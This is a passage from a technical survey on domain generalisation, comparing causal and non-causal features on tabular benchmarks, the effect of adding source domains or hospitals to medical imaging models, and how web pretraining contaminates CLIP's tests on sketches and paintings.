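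Five tasks had anti-causal columns. A model that used only these columns did no better in-domain than one that always gave the same answer, and on two of the tasks it did extremely badly out-of-domain. Surprisingly, adding the anti-causal columns to the causal or arguably causal ones improved out-of-domain accuracy on all five tasks.

A column that doesn't change the best guess by itself can change it in combination with other columns. Suppose 10% of people have diabetes and high blood pressure triples a person's odds of diabetes. Someone with high blood pressure has a 25% chance of diabetes, so the best guess is still "no". But if obesity and inactivity had already raised the chance to 40%, high blood pressure would raise it to 67% and change the best guess to "yes".

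Nastl and Hardt checked whether mistakes in the sorting explained the results by removing causal columns one at a time and adding others to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random sets of columns on each of 14 tasks. The only clear exception was predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly, with about 700 schools as sources and ten others as the target. Accuracy in the target schools rose when the model could not use the column for the skill that the question tested. That column is almost certainly a cause of the label, so the exception doesn't favour causal columns. The mix of skills differed greatly between the source and target schools, which may explain why the column reduced accuracy there.

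### Methods that look for causes or invariance

IRM and similar methods need at least two source domains with enough data, which only eight tasks provide. On those eight, none of the five causal methods beat standard models trained on the arguably causal columns. They usually scored between standard models trained on the causal columns and those trained on the arguably causal ones. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have found features similar to the hand-picked ones, or may have had little predictive power. Choosing settings by source accuracy may also have put IRM at a disadvantage, as it did on Colored MNIST.

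Algorithms that search for causes did no better. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of the six tasks it was run on. The PC algorithm, which infers causes from patterns of statistical independence, found some in four of 14 tasks, but several were implausible. For example, its output listed high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, when it is more likely an effect. Another algorithm, run on data from 1,000 people, identified being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

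### What the comparison leaves open

The worst-case guarantee for causal predictors holds only if the data include every direct cause of the label. The diabetes table has no column for age or family history, so even perfect sorting could not have produced a complete causal set. The sorting also depends on expert judgement, and changing one column at a time cannot rule out that several sorting mistakes together affect the results.

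The guarantee also requires the label to depend on its causes in the same way everywhere. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists have little reason to expect this. For instance, smaller classes may have improved results in Tennessee but much less in California.

The shifts may also have been too mild for causal features alone to do better. In simulations with a known causal structure, Nastl and Hardt gradually changed the features, the label or the hidden confounders in the target domain. Using all features was best unless the change was large and affected only the anti-causal ones, as in the infection example.

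Nastl and Hardt suggest that much of their result may be due to covariate shift between domains that all contain the same kinds of people, so the same classifier is best in every domain. If so, a developer should train the most accurate model possible on all columns.

They also describe a case in which a causal model might have helped. Data from 78 US hospitals showed that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Their death rate was lower because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A model that used these death rates to decide who could safely stay at home would make the dangerous mistake of treating asthma as a sign of lower risk. The policy was common across hospitals, so comparing the sources would probably not have revealed the problem, and someone had to know about the policy to find it.

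The study tests whether causal features transfer better. It provides little evidence on whether more source domains help, because it never varies their number and half the tasks have too few usable sources for methods that compare domains.

### The hidden-confounder explanation

The main reply comes from Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, who attribute these results to hidden confounders. Prashant, Khatami and colleagues, in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, give the formula behind the problem. If the hidden confounder is age, $A$, it becomes

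$$P(Y \mid X) = \mathbb{E}_{A \sim P(A \mid X)}\big[P(Y \mid X, A)\big]$$

A model that isn't given age has to average over the ages of people with a given exposure, and that average changes when the population changes.

One of the simulations by Reddy and colleagues, with the sign of the confounder reversed, fits the earlier case of old people who go out less and fall more seriously ill:

$$X \leftarrow -0.3A + N_X, \qquad Y \leftarrow X + 2A + N_Y$$

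Let $A$ be age relative to the average, and let age and both noise terms have variance 1 within each hospital. If the average of $A$ in a hospital is $m$, the best prediction of severity from exposure is

$$0.45X + 1.83m$$

The weight on exposure is the same in every hospital, but the constant depends on $m$, so no single predictor based on exposure is best everywhere, even though exposure is a cause. Pooling data can also distort the weight on exposure. With equal data from two hospitals where $m$ is −2 and 2, the pooled weight is about −1.07, so more exposure appears to make the illness milder. This happens because the hospital with older patients has less exposure and more severe cases. Reddy and colleagues found that IRM, V-REx and Group DRO made a similar mistake in their simulation.

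A column that isn't a cause can help here by standing in for age. Suppose the hospitals record how grey each patient's hair is, and greyness equals age plus some noise.

| Variance of the noise in hair colour | Weight on $m$ in the best prediction |
|---|---|
| No hair column | 1.83 |
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 |

The best prediction depends less on the hospital when the stand-in is better. Anti-causal columns can also serve as stand-ins. In the diabetes table, high blood pressure probably carries some information about the missing age.

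Columns that are neither causes nor effects may work this way too. Nastl and Hardt found that out-of-domain accuracy fell when they removed a person's relationship to the head of the household from the food stamps task, or the hospital from the sepsis task. They suggest that patients at different hospitals have different risks of sepsis.

This works only if the stand-in is stable. If people in the new town dye their hair, the column will mislead the model. Reddy and colleagues argue that extra informative columns make the relation between inputs and label more stable, but their proof relies on a step that they say "usually" holds.

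They also found that a model can recover the right relation from summary statistics of each domain, such as average exposure. In the example, average exposure is $-0.3m$, which determines $m$ exactly. But computing these statistics for a new hospital requires a sample of its inputs, which makes the method close to domain adaptation.

### Breaking down predictive information

Reddy and colleagues also try to show which properties of a model's features matter. They use *mutual information*, written $I(A;B)$, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A vertical bar means that a further variable is already known. For features $\Phi$, label $Y$, prediction $\hat Y$ and domain $E$, they derive

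$$I(Y;\hat Y) = I(\Phi;Y \mid E) - I(\Phi;Y \mid \hat Y) + \tfrac12\big[I(Y;E) + I(\Phi;E) - I(\Phi;E \mid Y) - I(Y;E \mid \Phi)\big]$$

The first term measures how informative the features are about the label within each domain, and the second measures the information that the prediction does not use. The bracket contains four differences between domains: in the labels, in the features, in the features given the label, and in the labels given the features.

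Suppose that half the patients in each of two hospitals are ill and half have a certain symptom, which always means illness in one hospital and health in the other. The first term is 1 bit, because the symptom perfectly predicts illness when the hospital is known. Half the bracket is −1 bit, so the symptom doesn't help predict illness when the hospital is unknown.

Reddy and colleagues then argue that the bracket is zero if a hidden confounder affects both inputs and label, and either the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs. From this they conclude that models should learn relationships specific to each domain, a claim that the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *When Shift Happens* repeats. The proof for the case where inputs cause the label uses two inequalities:

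$$I(\Phi;E \mid Y) \ge I(\Phi;E) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(Y;E) \ge I(Y;E \mid \Phi)$$

But for any three variables,

$$I(\Phi;E \mid Y) - I(\Phi;E) = I(Y;E \mid \Phi) - I(Y;E)$$

The inequalities make the left side at least zero and the right side at most zero, so they can hold together only if both sides are zero. In effect, the proof assumes its conclusion. The other case has the same problem. Even with a correct proof, a developer would not know which relationship holds in a hospital that supplied no data.

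### Accuracy on five TableShift tasks

Reddy and colleagues compared a plain neural network, Group DRO and IRM on five tasks, choosing the settings by accuracy on held-out source data. Each cell gives in-domain accuracy, then out-of-domain accuracy.

| Task | Plain network | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | 65.8%, 61.8% | 60.5%, 57.6% | 50.3%, 50.9% |
| Food stamps | 84.7%, 82.0% | 84.5%, 81.4% | 80.9%, 78.0% |
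| Diabetes | 87.7%, 83.2% | 87.5%, 82.9% | 42.5%, 43.5% |
| Income | 82.9%, 81.5% | 82.7%, 80.2% | 67.9%, 60.2% |
| Unemployment | 97.3%, 96.0% | 97.3%, 96.1% | 96.6%, 94.8% |
| Average | 83.7%, 80.9% | 82.5%, 79.6% | 67.7%, 65.5% |

IRM's results look like failed training. On food stamps, income and unemployment, its accuracy was identical in all five runs, and the drop in accuracy from source to target matches the change in label frequencies that Nastl and Hardt measured, so IRM almost certainly predicted the same label for everyone. On diabetes, its in-domain accuracy had a standard deviation of 36.5 points, which fits two runs that predicted diabetes for nobody and three that predicted it for everybody. All the diabetes training data came from White respondents, so IRM had no second domain to compare. Its low average is therefore weak evidence against invariance as a goal.

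They also trained models without tuning on the three nested sets of columns. The table gives average out-of-domain accuracy.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Plain network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

Most of the gain comes from adding the arguably causal columns, many of which may be real causes. Adding the remaining columns gained 0.3 points with boosted trees and lost 0.5 with the plain network. These averages support including a broad set of plausible causes more strongly than including clearly non-causal columns. The code for *When Shift Happens* uses Nastl and Hardt's published software, so these results aren't a fully independent replication.

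The evidence that hidden confounders explain the results on real data is also indirect. Reddy and colleagues show that inputs, labels and the relation between them all differ across domains, but other changes could have the same effect. For example, if two states have different rules for food stamps, the same household may qualify in only one. Some of the measurements must be wrong. Reddy and colleagues put the difference in labels for given inputs at about 2 bits on seven of eight tasks, but a yes-or-no label can carry at most 1 bit. They asked the language model GPT-4o for examples of possible confounders.

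Still, unrecorded causes are common, and the worked example shows how they can make a causal column unreliable. Severity may depend on exposure and age in the same way everywhere, but a developer who doesn't know patients' ages can't benefit from that by keeping only exposure. To defend the advice to use only causal columns, one would need real data in which those columns do better once the confounder is recorded, and Reddy and colleagues don't provide any.

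### Other evidence from 2025 and 2026

Results from newer models that use all columns are consistent with the advice to train the most accurate model possible. *LimiX* (2025) tested a large pretrained model for tables on ten TableShift datasets, where the model ranked at the top both in-domain and out-of-domain. The paper suggests that causal training data may have contributed, so the result doesn't show that causal ideas are useless.

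*CAFE* (2026) gives more direct support for using causal knowledge. Its method uses an approximate causal structure to guide how it builds new columns from existing ones. On census data, its models kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of their in-domain performance when tested on another state or a later year. On two of the three shifts, models using columns that a rival method built from correlations did worse out-of-domain than models using the original columns. These results suggest that causal knowledge can help in constructing features, but the paper doesn't test whether developers should discard non-causal ones.

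Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, attribute the poor record of invariant predictors to two familiar problems: invariant features can't always be identified from the source domains, and they can predict poorly in a particular target domain. They propose collecting a few labelled examples from the target, which changes the problem from domain generalisation to domain adaptation.

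In their illustration, a model predicts skin cancer in a population with a different range of skin tones. One symptom changes with skin tone, and nobody knows whether another does. Causal knowledge therefore leaves two candidate predictors, one that uses only causes and one that also uses the second symptom. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that choosing reliably between candidates takes a number of labelled target examples roughly proportional to

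$$\frac{\log(\text{number of candidates})}{\text{difference in their target errors}}$$

Halving the difference doubles the number of examples needed. Large shifts tend to make the difference large, so a few labelled examples are then enough to benefit from causal knowledge. When the difference is very small, no method can choose reliably, but the wrong choice does little harm.

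## Experiments that change the number and choice of source domains

Nastl and Hardt compared sets of columns and kept the source domains fixed. Experiments that change the domains have to separate the effect of variety from the effect of more data, since adding a domain usually adds data too.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 X-rays from one hospital and can get another 10,000 from a second. The developer can test whether the extra data are worth using by comparing a model trained on all 20,000 with one trained on the first hospital's alone. But if the larger set helps, 10,000 more X-rays from the first hospital might have helped just as much. Training on 5,000 from each hospital keeps the total at 10,000 and isolates the effect of variety, but the model may do badly if 5,000 X-rays are too few to learn what illness looks like at either hospital. A good study therefore reports both comparisons.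 The same problem comes up when developers choose mixing ratios for web-scale data or decide how many simulated worlds to train an agent in.

Tests that leave out one centre at a time have a related flaw. Leaving out the largest centre also leaves the least training data, so a poor result there may be due to the smaller training set rather than to how unusual the centre is. *Domain Shift in Breast DCE-MRI Tumor Segmentation* (2026) therefore stresses the need to balance such tests by sample size and class.

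Which domains are used as sources can also matter more than how many there are. In a collection of four domains, holding one out as the target leaves only three single sources, three pairs and one set of three to train on. If one of the three sources is much more useful than the others, average accuracy will rise with the number of sources simply because a larger set is more likely to include that source.

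### A bound that depends on the number of domains

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, bound the gap between a model's average risk over all possible domains and its average error on the training data. There are $m$ source domains with $n$ examples each. With probability at least $1 - 3\delta$, the gap for every permitted model is at most

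$$2\,\hat{\mathcal R}_{D_1,\dots,D_m} + \frac{2q}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \hat{\mathcal R}^i_n + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}\right) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{m\,\mathrm{Inv}^2 K}}\right)$$

The Rademacher complexity $\hat{\mathcal R}$ measures how well a set of models can fit noise. The first term applies it to whole domains, and is large if, for any random division of the sources into two groups, some model does badly on one group and well on the other. The second term applies it to the examples within each domain. The factor $q$ in that term limits how fast the loss can change with the prediction. The third term reflects the limited number of examples per domain, and the last reflects the limited number of domains. $\mathrm{Inv}$ is larger when the features have similar distributions in all domains, and $K$ is a lower bound on the curvature of the space in which the features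 lie.

The last term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, so halving it takes four times as many domains. This rate doesn't depend on the geometry. If the loss is always between 0 and 1, replacing one source domain changes the average risk over the sources by at most $1/m$, and the standard argument then gives $1/\sqrt{m}$ without using curvature.

For a fixed total of $N$ examples, each domain has $n = N/m$ examples and the third term grows as $\sqrt{m/N}$. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when $m$ is proportional to $\sqrt{N}$, and adding more domains than that makes the bound worse. This is partly because the proof treats the examples in each domain separately. An earlier bound by Gouk and colleagues, which the paper quotes, instead has a term that depends on the total number of examples.

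The bound is too loose to predict what happens with a handful of sources. Suppose the permitted models include one that is always right on the source domains and one that is always wrong. The first term alone is then 100 percentage points with one source, which is the largest gap possible, at least 50 with two or three, and at least 31 with six. The proof also assumes that the domains are independent draws from one population and that the same labelling rule holds in all of them, so it does not cover concept shift, in which extra sources could expose a spurious feature.

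### One, two, three and six sources

Wang and colleagues used PACS, Office-Home and Digits-DG (four collections of digit images) to test the effect of the number of source domains. They used pooled training with a pretrained ResNet-18. For each target, they trained on one, two or three of the other domains, and then on six, consisting of the three real sources and three artificial ones made with MixStyle, a method that blends the feature statistics of images from two sources.

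For most of the twelve targets, the gap between target error and training error shrank as the number of sources grew. The exceptions were Photo in PACS, where the results fluctuated at random, and Clipart in Office-Home, where the number of sources made less difference. Wang and colleagues conjecture that extra sources hardly matter for Photo because it already resembles the source domains closely, and that the sources cover Clipart poorly because it is so distinctive.

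The trend is weaker evidence for adding sources than it looks, partly because the total amount of data was not fixed. Single sources in PACS have between 1,670 and 3,929 images, while sets of three have between 6,062 and 8,321. Also, the step from three to six sources adds only blends of existing images, whereas the earlier steps added images from new sources.

The gap between target error and training error can also shrink while target error rises. If a model trained on one source has a training error of 2% and a target error of 30%, and a model trained on three sources has 8% and 34%, the gap falls from 28 to 26 points even though the second model makes more mistakes on the target. Training error may well rise as sources are added, because the network has more varied images to fit. But if the network fits its training images almost perfectly in every case, the gap nearly equals the target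 error, and the fall in the gap does mean higher accuracy on the target.

### More variety from the same images

Researchers can also increase variety by altering the images they already have. In *Improving Generalization with Domain Convex Game*, Lv, Liang and colleagues (2023) did this with a Fourier transform, which splits an image into amplitude (mostly colour and texture) and phase (mostly outlines and layout). They mixed each image's amplitude with that of another, kept the phase, and counted every altered image as a new domain. As the number of these domains grew, accuracy on Cartoon and Sketch, two of the targets in PACS, sometimes fell, both with pooled training and with FACT, an established augmentation method. Losing performance by adding a source is called *negative transfer*.

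Lv and colleagues suggest two causes: the model may not make good use of the extra variety, and some of the images may be noisy or redundant. They address the first with a penalty on diminishing returns. Let $G(S)$ be the loss on a held-out source domain after one training step on a set of examples $S$. For two sets $S$ and $T$, the penalty is

$$\max\{0,\ G(S\cup T) + G(S\cap T) - G(S) - G(T)\}$$

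This is positive when $T$ adds less to $S$ than to the examples the two sets share. They address the second cause by dropping the examples that contribute most to the penalty.

Pooled training on the original PACS images averaged 79.9% accuracy, and adding the altered images raised this to 83.4%. Dropping the worst examples raised it further to 84.4%, using the penalty alone raised it to 85.6%, and combining the two raised it to 86.3%. The gain from dropping examples supports the suggestion that some of the data were useless or harmful. The altered images helped overall, but adding more altered domains sometimes reduced accuracy, and occasionally still reduced it a little when both remedies were used.

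Somavarapu, Ma and Kira (2020), in *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization*, show more clearly which sources matter. They trained on three PACS domains and gave 10% of the images the style of a picture from another source domain. They then limited which domains could supply styles. All three sets of labelled images stayed in training, so the amount of labelled data never changed.

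| Target | Styles from all three sources | Best single source of styles | Worst single source of styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 96.3% | 96.5% (cartoon) | 96.2% (sketch) |
| Art | 83.2% | 83.3% (photo) | 78.2% (cartoon) |
| Cartoon | 78.9% | 78.8% (photo) | 77.6% (sketch) |
| Sketch | 79.9% | 79.6% (cartoon) | 74.0% (photo) |

When the target was sketches, every combination that included cartoon styles scored between 79.6% and 80.7%, while those without them scored between 74.0% and 75.4%. Photo styles mattered in the same way when the target was art. On these two targets, average accuracy rises with the number of style sources only because a larger set is more likely to include the useful one. This could also explain part of the trend that Wang and colleagues found.

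Training on all three sources was never more than 0.8 points below the best choice, whereas training on the wrong single source lost five or six points on art and sketches. A developer who doesn't know which source will be useful should therefore use all of them, at least when the domains are styles. The choice made almost no difference on photographs. The network had been pretrained on photographs and scored about 96% whichever sources it used, which may also be why the number of sources had no clear effect on Photo in the previous experiment.

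Much of the benefit didn't require several domains. Average accuracy over the four targets was 83.5% when each image could take styles only from its own domain, and 84.6% both when styles came from the other sources and when they came from an outside collection of paintings.

### When a second hospital makes a model worse

In the cow example, a third country made pasture a less reliable clue. The usual argument for varied data in medicine is the same. Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, explain that data from several places dilute patterns specific to any one of them. But combining two sources can create a misleading pattern that neither contained. For example, if two hospitals have different disease rates, a model trained on both can predict disease partly by recognising the hospital, which would not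 help if all the patients came from one hospital.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, measured the effect with four public collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest. They treated each collection as a hospital and used nine yes-or-no labels, such as whether a patient had pneumonia. For each label, they trained one network on a single hospital and another on that hospital plus a second. They tested both networks on new patients from the two hospitals.

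They divided the test patients into four groups, the ill and the healthy at each hospital, and measured *worst-group accuracy*, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. If the disease is rare, a model that calls everybody healthy would have high average accuracy but a worst-group accuracy of zero.

Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings (43%). When Compton and colleagues cut the combined data to the size of the first hospital's dataset, adding the second hospital lowered it in 51% of settings. The extra images therefore account for some of the benefit of a second hospital, but variety or similarity to the test data still helped in about half the settings.

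#### How the hospital becomes a clue

In the MIMIC collection 6.8% of patients have pneumonia, and in the NIH collection 1.3% do. Suppose some shadow on an X-ray makes the odds of pneumonia 20 times higher. A patient with that shadow then has a 59% chance of pneumonia at MIMIC and a 21% chance at NIH. A model that recognises the hospital will diagnose pneumonia in the MIMIC patient but not in the NIH patient, though their lungs look the same. A model that can't distinguish the hospitals would give both patients a chance of about 52% and diagnose pneumonia in both.

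Recognising the hospital from an image and using its disease rate to make predictions raises average accuracy as long as the disease rates stay the same, so training rewards it. But the model makes more errors on ill patients at the hospital where the disease is rare and on healthy patients at the hospital where it is more common. At a third hospital, the model would apply the disease rate of whichever training hospital the images resembled.

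Networks can easily recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Compton and colleagues found that the internal features of networks trained to detect disease identified the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals absent from training, but identified the disease with only 70–80% accuracy. A network trained to recognise the hospital from the central 8 by 8 pixels of an image chose correctly among four hospitals in 73% of cases.

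The pattern of errors suggests that the networks used the hospital clue. In 37 of the 47 settings where performance fell, accuracy rose for patients who would be classified correctly from that clue alone and fell for the others. In 44 of the 47, the group with the lowest accuracy was one that would be misclassified from the clue alone.

Recognising the hospital probably doesn't explain all of the damage. For most diseases, the damage was greater when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original one. If recognising the hospital were all that mattered, adding one with a much higher rate should do similar harm, because the hospital would be just as informative. But adding a hospital with few ill patients also lowers the disease rate in the merged data, which makes a model less likely to diagnose the disease anywhere. Many of the models already missed most ill patients. The median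 worst-group accuracy was 16% for pneumonia and 36% for an enlarged heart, so a small change in how readily a model diagnosed disease could have had a large effect. Extra hospitals nearly always helped with enlarged hearts but seldom with pneumonia.

#### When balancing helps

One remedy is to remove healthy patients from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the two rates match. This breaks the overall link between hospital and disease, and it also raises the disease rate in the merged data. The results depended on whether the second hospital had done harm in the first place:

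- In the 47 settings where the second hospital had lowered worst-group accuracy, balancing improved on the unbalanced data in 45. In 33 of those, the balanced pair also beat the single hospital.
- In the 61 settings where the second hospital had not done harm, balancing made the result worse in 26, probably because it discards data.

Balancing helped most when the two disease rates were very different. It was also more reliable when the total amount of data was fixed, so that the balanced set was no smaller than the unbalanced one. Worst-group accuracy fell in 16% of settings when the total was fixed, compared with 27% when it was not.

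Even when disease rates are equal, recognising the hospital can still help a model predict disease. For example, if one hospital has sharper scanners, a faint shadow may be stronger evidence of disease there than at the other. Compton and colleagues tested only removing patients. Giving some patients more weight would avoid losing data, though earlier work suggests that the two methods perform about equally well.

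Both hospitals supplied test patients, so this experiment did not test the model on an unseen domain. Adding the second hospital's data should have been unusually likely to help, since it matched half of the test. Its frequent failure to help is a warning for developers, but the 43% figure may not apply to a third hospital. The choice of measure also matters. According to Compton and colleagues, Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that training on two sources improved average accuracy on a test set from both.

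### Leaving out a whole medical centre

*ActiTect* (2026) addresses the question of unseen domains more directly. Its models use recordings from wrist-worn motion sensors to screen for REM sleep behaviour disorder, in which people act out their dreams. The researchers first trained a model on data from one centre and tested it on others. They then pooled data from several centres for training and tested on the centre left out, repeating this for each centre.

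On the same external data, training on several centres brought no clear gain over training on one. The multi-centre models ranked patients by risk about as well as the single-centre model, as measured by AUROC (the chance that a model gives a random ill person a higher score than a random healthy one). Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on ill and healthy people, was slightly lower. The two measures can differ because balanced accuracy depends on the score threshold for classing someone as ill, and the best threshold may vary between centres.

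Ploddi and colleagues describe a 2022 study with a similar result. It trained a separate model on each of several healthcare databases, combined the models and tested the combination on a database left out of training. The combination ranked new patients better, but its predicted probabilities were still poorly calibrated, meaning they didn't match how often patients became ill. Better ranking alone isn't enough for a doctor who treats everyone above a 10% risk, because that decision depends on accurate probabilities.

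In earlier work described in *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system* (2023), the size of the training set mattered more than having two institutions or several scanners. The model had learned from 806 examinations at one institution. Adding 204 from a second collection did not improve its accuracy on test patients from either source. However, the second collection was much smaller than the first, so this was a weak test of whether variety helps.

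Many multi-centre studies compare accuracy at new and familiar sites without changing the number of sources. *Intelligent diagnosis of major depressive disorder with edge convolution and contrastive learning* (2026) used brain scans from ten sites. Accuracy was 66.2% when the test site was absent from training and 67.8% when all sites were mixed. *Four-Source Voxel-Level 3D-CNN With Hierarchical Feature Fusion of rs-fMRI and sMRI Derivatives* (2026) classified attention deficit hyperactivity disorder at seven sites. Accuracy was slightly higher on unseen sites (75.8%) than in the mixed-site test (74.8%).

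These small differences suggest that the models didn't depend much on recognising the site, but the two kinds of test used different amounts of training data. In the seven-site study, the models trained on 80% of the participants in the mixed test and on about 86% on average when one site was left out. Accuracy near 70% also leaves less room for a large drop than accuracy near 95%.

Averages over sites also hide large differences. *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* (2026) tested its method on each of 17 sites in turn, after training on the other 16. Accuracy on the first four was 63%, 80%, 88% and 75%. The number of source domains was the same each time, so the 25-point spread must have other causes, such as which site was held out or chance in small samples.

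### Choosing which sources to use

If some sources help and others do harm, a developer would like to select the helpful ones. Miao and Sankaran (2022) tried two methods, both of which divide the source data into subsets and use labelled target data to judge them. The first trains a model on each of hundreds of random mixtures of the subsets and keeps the mixture with the lowest target error. The second adds data in small batches, checks after each batch whether target accuracy rose, and gradually draws more often from subsets that have helped. This is called a *bandit* method, after a gambler choosing which slot machine to play.

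In a simulation where the relation between inputs and output changed over time, both methods chose mostly recent data and did better than random selection. When the relation stayed constant, neither method helped. On Californian house prices, with one region as the target, the bandit method had consistently lower error than random selection. It favoured a group of homes with prices and local incomes similar to those in the target region, even though other groups were geographically closer.

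Selection was less useful on tissue slides from five hospitals. The researchers used the fifth hospital as the target and divided the source data by hospital, by visual similarity or at random.

| Source data | Typical target accuracy | Did the way of dividing the data matter? |
|---|---|---|
| All five hospitals, with different images from the fifth | 80–90% | Little |
| Only the other four hospitals | 60–75% | No clear effect |

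Having some data from the target hospital made a large difference, but choosing among the other four hospitals did not. This is discouraging for a developer with no target data, because the bandit method used labelled target images to guide its choice and still found no combination of the other hospitals that did better than random subsets. However, this result comes from only one dataset, and the other hospitals may have been about equally useful.

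In a further experiment, Miao and Sankaran took a model trained on the first four hospitals and varied the number of images available from the fifth. A few images were enough if the method could use them repeatedly, and adding more helped little. This fits Kostin and colleagues' advice to collect a few labelled target examples.

Without target data, a developer has to judge sources by how they affect one another. Lv and colleagues did this by scoring and filtering examples according to their effect on a held-out source domain. Such a filter can find data that worsen performance on all the source domains, but it may also discard the one unusual source that resembles the target.

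Researchers can also build a source domain for the purpose. In *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in a Target Domain by Generalizing Basic Visual Factors*, Saranrittichai, Mummadi and colleagues (2022) trained a network on pictures in which each kind of fruit had only one colour, and tested it on the same kinds of fruit in other colours. They added easily produced artificial images of unrelated objects, which showed every combination of shape, colour, texture, brightness and background. This helped the network recognise fruit in unfamiliar colours, and also worked for animals and clothes.

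With the added images, the network learned to represent shape and colour separately. For the hardest cases, the researchers also had to specify that the kind of fruit depends on shape, so the improvement came partly from human knowledge. The network had also trained on fruit pictures, so the test covered new combinations within a familiar domain. A developer who suspects a particular shortcut could use the same idea to design a source domain in which that shortcut fails.

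## Large-scale pretraining with the target domain removed

In the experiments with image styles, pretraining on photographs probably hid the effect of the source domains when photographs were the target. Pretraining on web data makes this problem much bigger because the web also contains sketches, paintings and cartoons. If a model pretrained on the web is trained further on three styles and tested on a fourth, a high score may only mean that the model had already seen the fourth style.

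Most of the evidence concerns CLIP (contrastive language–image pretraining), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image network and a text network, each of which outputs a vector. Training makes the vectors of an image and its caption similar and the vectors of mismatched pairs dissimilar. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and picks the closest. Doing this without further training on the task is called *zero-shot* classification.

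Web data can spoil a test of generalisation to sketches in two ways. In *sample contamination*, the training data include the test sketches or near-copies of them, and deleting the duplicates solves the problem. In *domain contamination*, the training data include other sketches, so the model has already learned how sketches depict things, even though every test item is new to it.

Domain contamination matters when people take a model's results on sketches as evidence about domains that the web doesn't cover, such as scans from a hospital that has never published any. It does no harm to someone who only wants a model that recognises sketches.

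### Earlier explanations of CLIP's robustness

CLIP lost much less accuracy on sketches and paintings than older networks trained on ImageNet, and researchers disagreed about why. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) describes three earlier findings that it builds on or revises.

Alex Fang and colleagues showed in 2022 that CLIP's robustness came from its training data, and that the number of images, the use of captions and the training objective mattered little. It remained unclear which property of the data helped. The photographs may have been so varied that CLIP learned to recognise a dog in any style, or the data may simply have contained many drawings of dogs.

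Also in 2022, Thao Nguyen and colleagues mixed training data from several web sources. The models were about as robust as one would expect from averaging the sources, so mixing brought no special benefit. But each source already covered several domains, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a domain is missing.

In 2023 Mayilvahanan and other colleagues removed images from CLIP's training data that closely resembled the standard test images. CLIP still generalised well, which seemed to show that it didn't depend on having seen the test domain. The 2024 paper challenges that reading because the filtered dataset still had 187 million images, at least 6.4% of which were drawings, paintings or similar pictures.

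### Separating photographs from drawings

To remove a whole domain, Mayilvahanan and colleagues first had to find it among the some 200 million captioned images left in LAION-400M, a public web dataset, after near-duplicates were removed. They classified the images by texture. Images that preserve fine texture, such as photographs, counted as *natural*, and those with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, counted as *renditions*. Images with elements of both, or of neither, counted as ambiguous.

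One annotator labelled 19,000 images from the web dataset, of which 13,000 served to train classifiers that sort images by domain. Two more annotators relabelled 3,000 of the others, and the majority vote matched the original labels for 93% of them. The researchers then set the classifiers to accept only clear cases, so that 98% of the validation images accepted as natural, or as renditions, really were. This strictness had a price: the classifiers found only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions. Applied to the full dataset, they produced two new ones:

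- *LAION-Natural*, with about 57 million natural images.
- *LAION-Rendition*, with about 16 million renditions.

Renditions made up 7.9% to 13.9% of the original web data, depending on how strict the classifiers were. They made up 0.4% to 1.2% of ImageNet, so sketches had been a much harder test for networks trained on ImageNet.

The test sets also needed cleaning. Among 1,000 hand-labelled images from the "painting" part of DomainNet, 101 were natural and 104 were ambiguous. In the part meant to contain only real photographs, 111 were renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the same classifiers to remove such images.

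### CLIP without renditions

They then trained CLIP from scratch on four datasets of about 57 million images each. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, five of natural images and seven of renditions.

| Training data | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million natural images replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million natural images replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
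| Random sample of the web data | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 16 million images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by about one point. Training on the random sample gave nearly the same accuracy on renditions, although by the classifiers' estimates the sample contained only 4.5 to 8 million renditions. The many ambiguous images in the sample may have helped.

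The model trained only on natural images scored 22.0% on renditions in the uncleaned tests. About four percentage points of that score therefore seem to have come from images that didn't belong in the tests.

Training on more photographs did not close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. At each size, they divided the accuracy of the model trained on natural images by that of a model trained on the same number of random web images. The ratio stayed near 0.4 for most rendition tests and was around 1 or higher for natural tests. They expect the same at larger scales, but this is an extrapolation, since many current models train on far more data. The ratio would have to rise if the web-trained model approached perfect accuracy while the other model kept improving.

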